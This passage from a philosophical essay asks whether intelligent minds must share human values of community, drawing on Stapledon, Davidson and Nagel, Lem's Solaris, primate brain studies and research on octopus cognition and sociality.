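Stapledon replied that any race able to handle matter must share some of our senses, and that we could still comprehend any others it had, such as an electrical one. He was partly right about the second point. Some fish find their way in muddy water by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce, and biologists, who lack this sense, have worked out how it works. But we may not be able to know what it is *like* to have it, a problem Nagel raised about bats.

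But creatures could perceive the same matter in different ways. One might detect a rock by its gravity or radioactivity and have no sense that we would recognise. Earlier in the same lecture, Stapledon imagined what he called the wildest fantasy, flame-like organisms that lived in the sun on atomic energy and might be more intelligent than humans. It is hard to say which of our senses such a being would share. Perhaps it would feel warmth, though hardly as we do.

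Suppose he was right about senses all the same. Senses determine what a creature can find out, but a stoat and a rabbit can see the same field and hear the same rustle in the grass and still want very different things. In Wells's story, by contrast, Nunez cannot convince the villagers that sight exists, yet he and one of them fall in love. Despite their different senses, he and the villagers agree a good deal about what makes life worth living, because they are all human.

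Creatures that share a physical world probably share some needs. Any living body needs energy and can be harmed, so we would expect most evolved creatures to act in ways that keep them alive. But a creature can meet those needs without caring about anyone it encounters.

### Could we recognise a mind that shared almost nothing with ours?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) gave a stronger reason to think that minds cannot differ from ours in almost every way. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he considered how we could understand a speaker whose language we did not know. Suppose an explorer hears an alien make a certain noise whenever rain begins. To guess that the noise means "rain", she must assume that the alien has noticed the rain and is usually right about such things. If she supposed that most of its beliefs were false, the noise could mean anything.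 Davidson concluded that disagreement makes sense only against a much larger background of agreement. He also argued that any evidence that an activity could not be translated into our language would be evidence that it was not speech.

Davidson later argued in *Expressing Evaluations* (1984) that something similar holds for values. An interpreter has to work out what a speaker wants and what he believes at the same time, and she can do so only if many of his wants make sense to her. If an alien kept touching a hot stone for no further purpose, and seemed to scream in agony each time, she would suspect she had misunderstood the scream.

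This might explain why Stapledon called it "nonsense" to suppose that developed beings could permanently seek quite different values. But Davidson requires only general agreement, mostly about ordinary things. The alien has to believe that rain is wet and want, by and large, to avoid injury, but it does not have to want friends. We can easily interpret Caligula, or a lighthouse keeper who is glad to see the supply boat leave.

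The method is also biased toward sociable species. An explorer learns what aliens think mostly by talking with them, and those who want nothing to do with anybody are the least likely to talk. After speaking with a hundred species, she might report that all of them enjoy conversation, even if many of the species she never spoke with do not.

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* that what exists does not depend on what we are able to think about. He asked us to imagine a world in which nobody ever developed beyond the mental age of nine. Its inhabitants could never grasp some truths about their world, including the laws of electromagnetism. If one of them speculated that there were such truths, a follower of Davidson among them might tell him that the idea was empty. We can see that the follower would be wrong, because we know some of those truths. Likewise, there may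 be beings who understand truths that we could never grasp.

Nagel's example is convincing about concepts, but it is less clear that it extends to values, since adults and nine-year-olds both like their friends and hate being ill. A follower of Davidson can also ask what makes something a mind if nobody like us could ever detect its thoughts. Nagel can answer this at least for conscious beings, since by his criterion a creature can be conscious whether or not anyone else can tell. If Davidson is right, every mind we meet will share a great deal with us, though perhaps not the things Stapledon cared about. But if Nagel is right, a claim about *all* conscious beings may also cover minds we could never recognise. Stapledon's confidence about those minds is unjustified, because we can have no evidence about what they value.

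### The ocean in *Solaris*

Stanisław Lem described a possible mind of this kind in his novel *Solaris* (1961). An ocean that seems to be alive covers almost all of a distant planet. It keeps the planet in a stable orbit around two suns, which should be impossible, and forms enormous structures that generations of scientists have classified without understanding. After the psychologist Kris Kelvin arrives at the research station, he wakes to find a woman who looks and talks like his wife, who killed herself years before. The ocean has apparently made her from his memories, and it has sent visitors to his colleagues too. Nobody discovers whether it means the visitors as gifts, torture or an experiment, or whether it means anything by them at all. One of the scientists says bitterly that people want mirrors, not other worlds.

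The ocean meets Stapledon's condition for having senses in common with us. It perceives and handles matter far more skilfully than any human being, and has even found out what is in a man's mind. Yet there is no sign that it regards him as somebody, and even its most intimate act may be indifferent to him.

The two philosophers would disagree about what the scientists should conclude. On Davidson's view, if the scientists can find no beliefs or desires that make sense of the ocean's behavior, they have no good reason to say that it thinks. Nagel would allow that it may be conscious anyway. Stapledon could point out that the ocean is alone on its planet and, like the recluse, may never have become a person. He could also say that it might be trying, clumsily, to make friends with the only material it has.

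Lem designed the ocean to be impossible to interpret, so his novel is not evidence that such a mind is possible. But it shows how hard it would be to apply Stapledon's claim even after meeting an alien. The claim concerns developed beings, and the tests of lucidity that suit human judges, such as predicting what others feel or restating an opponent's view, require some shared means of communication. Nobody could give the ocean these tests, so it couldn't fail them. At the end of the book, a hopeful reader could see curiosity in the wave that flows around Kelvin's outstretched, gloved hand several times, without quite touching it, before it stops responding.

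### Does intelligence come from living together?

Animals offer better evidence than novels, since some have minds with evolutionary histories very different from ours. Stapledon's claim would be more plausible if intelligence could evolve only in social animals. Every highly developed mind would then descend from social ancestors, and Darwin's argument about conscience would apply to all such minds.

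The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed something like this for primates in *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976). He thought that finding food seldom requires as much ingenuity as dealing with ingenious companions. An animal has to remember who helped whom, guess what a rival will do, and respond before the rival guesses in turn. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar reported that primates with a relatively large neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which is especially large in humans, tend to live in larger groups. The idea is now known as the social intelligence or social brain hypothesis.

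The hypothesis supports Stapledon's view less than it seems to. The primates Humphrey describes use their intelligence partly to outwit one another, and a monkey can work out when its rival is looking away without wishing it well. Social life might therefore produce awareness of others without any respect for them.

A larger comparison later cast doubt on the hypothesis. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, examined more than 140 primate species, allowing for body size and how closely the species were related. Diet predicted the size of a species' brain, but measures of social life, including group size, did not. Fruit-eaters had about 25 per cent more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same weight. Fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and may need extracting from a shell, so getting enough of it may require a better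 memory and more skill. Fruit is also richer than leaves, so it may supply the energy that a large brain uses.

This result has not ended the dispute. The team measured whole brains, whereas Dunbar's hypothesis mainly concerned the neocortex, and brain size is only a rough guide to an animal's mental abilities. Another comparison of primates that year, by Powell, Isler and Barton, found that the results depended a good deal on which dataset researchers used. And no primate is truly solitary. Even orangutans, which spend much of their adult lives alone, spend years with their mothers first.

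### The octopus

An octopus has no such childhood. In most species, the father leaves before the eggs hatch, and the female guards them, stops eating and dies at about the time they hatch. The young feed themselves from the start, and most octopuses live for only a year or two, largely alone. This is close to the life of the recluse.

Octopuses are also clever. They can learn to navigate mazes and open jars, and some carry halved coconut shells to hide in later. A common octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, about as many as a dog, though most are in its arms. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was probably a small wormlike animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. Octopus intelligence therefore evolved almost entirely separately from human intelligence, so studying it is about as close as anyone on Earth can get to studying an alien's.

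Octopuses are probably sentient. In *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus* (2021), the biologist Robyn Crook injected octopuses with dilute acid in a chamber they had previously liked, and afterwards they avoided it. When she gave them a local anaesthetic in another chamber, the injured octopuses came to prefer that one, while uninjured octopuses did not. A reflex would explain why an octopus pulls its arm away, but not why it later prefers the chamber where it got the anaesthetic. This is good evidence but not proof, since the behaviour might conceivably occur without any feeling. In 2022 the United Kingdom included octopuses and their relatives in a law on the welfare of sentient animals.

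*Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio and colleagues, 2019) asks why such animals are intelligent, since the usual theories link intelligence to long lives and complicated societies, and octopuses have neither. It suggests that the loss of the external shell was decisive. Without it, the ancestors of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish could move more freely and reach new kinds of prey, but their soft bodies were exposed to predators. Both changes would have favoured flexible behaviour. The constant danger would also have favoured breeding early and dying young, since an animal that is likely to be eaten soon gains little by waiting to breed. Researchers cannot test this hypothesis about the distant past by experiment, but later evidence fits it fairly well. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Muthukrishna and colleagues, 2024) compared 79 species and linked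 brain size to habitat, not to social life.

Calling octopuses solitary is a slight exaggeration. At two sites in an Australian bay, octopuses live close together, and *In the line of fire* (2022), by Peter Godfrey-Smith and colleagues, reports that they throw silt and shells, sometimes hitting one another. They seem to be neighbours only in the sense that they live near each other. In another species, the larger Pacific striped octopus, pairs have shared a den in captivity.

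Some octopuses also hunt with fish. For *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups*, Sampaio and colleagues (2024) filmed 13 such groups in the Red Sea and reconstructed their movements in three dimensions. The fish, especially goatfish, explored the reef and influenced where the group went. The octopus influenced whether and when the group moved, and reached into crevices that the fish could not enter. Octopuses sometimes punched fish, most often groupers that waited for food without helping to find it.

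This shows that an octopus can adjust its behavior to several partners of other species, which is more social skill than most people expected of it. But this is not community in Stapledon's sense, because there is no reason to think the octopus would lose anything if someone replaced every goatfish in the group with an equally energetic one. Its relationship with the fish resembles the merchant's with his supplier.

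Another experiment suggests that octopuses may have a capacity for company that they seldom use. Edsinger and Dölen (2018), in *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus*, gave octopuses MDMA (ecstasy), which makes people feel close to one another. The octopuses then spent more time near a cage containing another octopus, and touched it more. The sample was tiny, and a drugged animal's wish for contact is poor evidence of what the species values. Stapledon himself distinguishes capacity from tendency, so he could not count these octopuses as evidence for his view merely because a drug can make them sociable.

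Octopus senses support part of Stapledon's answer to the audience and cast doubt on the rest. An octopus tastes what it touches, using receptors in its suckers. Sepela and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental microbiomes drive chemotactile sensation in octopus*, found that some of these receptors respond to substances made by bacteria, which differ between fresh and rotting crabs and between healthy eggs and eggs that the mother has rejected. Humans lack this sense but can understand how it works, as he predicted. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with lenses, which evolved separately. So two distantly related animals can share a sense and investigate the same crab without this making them want the same kind of life.

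### Which versions of the claim does the octopus refute?

The table applies the nine versions of the universality claim to the octopus, on the assumption that octopuses are conscious and that at least some of them have no interest in others except for food, mating or safety.

| Who | They do value both | They would if they developed | They ought to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conscious being | Refuted | Not refuted, since no octopus has developed that far | Refuted only if nobody ought to do what they cannot |
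| Every self-aware person | Not refuted, since there is no good evidence that octopuses know themselves as subjects | Not refuted | Not refuted |
| Every sufficiently developed person | Not refuted | Not refuted | Not refuted |

A newborn baby was already a counterexample to the version in the top left. A defender can reply that the baby will value other people in time, but this reply doesn't apply to an octopus that lives alone, because it is already an adult.

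The octopus is a counterexample to the claim about community more than to the claim about growth. Octopuses explore and learn a great deal in their short lives, and in one experiment two of them repeatedly squirted a floating bottle towards a current that carried it back, which looks very like play. Perhaps they value something like the exercise of their abilities. If so, an animal can have one half of Stapledon's ideal without the other. This is only a slight problem for his view that there is no true personality outside true community, since he would not have called an octopus a person.

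The octopus doesn't refute Stapledon's claim, which covers only developed persons, but it undermines one possible argument for it, that any clever mind must have come from a social species. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for intelligence without fellowship in principle, and the octopus is a fairly intelligent animal with very little fellowship. This makes the recluse somewhat easier to believe in. If the ancestors of octopuses had lived for fifty years instead of two, one of their descendants might have come to understand itself and its world in considerable detail without ever having had a companion.

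A defender could reply that solitary species can become clever but only social ones become persons, because persons depend on what others have already learnt. Octopuses die before they can teach their young anything, so each one has to begin again, and there may be a limit to what any mind can discover alone in one lifetime. Every animal known to use language is social. The octopus fits this suggestion as well as it fits the rival one. But even if the suggestion is right, it shows only that every person has a history of company, as the lighthouse keeper did.

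The octopus is not wholly indifferent to others, either. In 2014 Bruce Robison and colleagues reported that a deep-sea octopus off California had guarded a single clutch of eggs for 53 months, and that they never saw her eat during their visits. Darwin thought that the social instincts apparently grew out of affection between parents and young, and extended to others when the young stayed with their parents for a long time. If the mothers in some line of octopuses survived the hatching and their young stayed with them, that line might form a society. Its members might then value one another because of how they had come to live.
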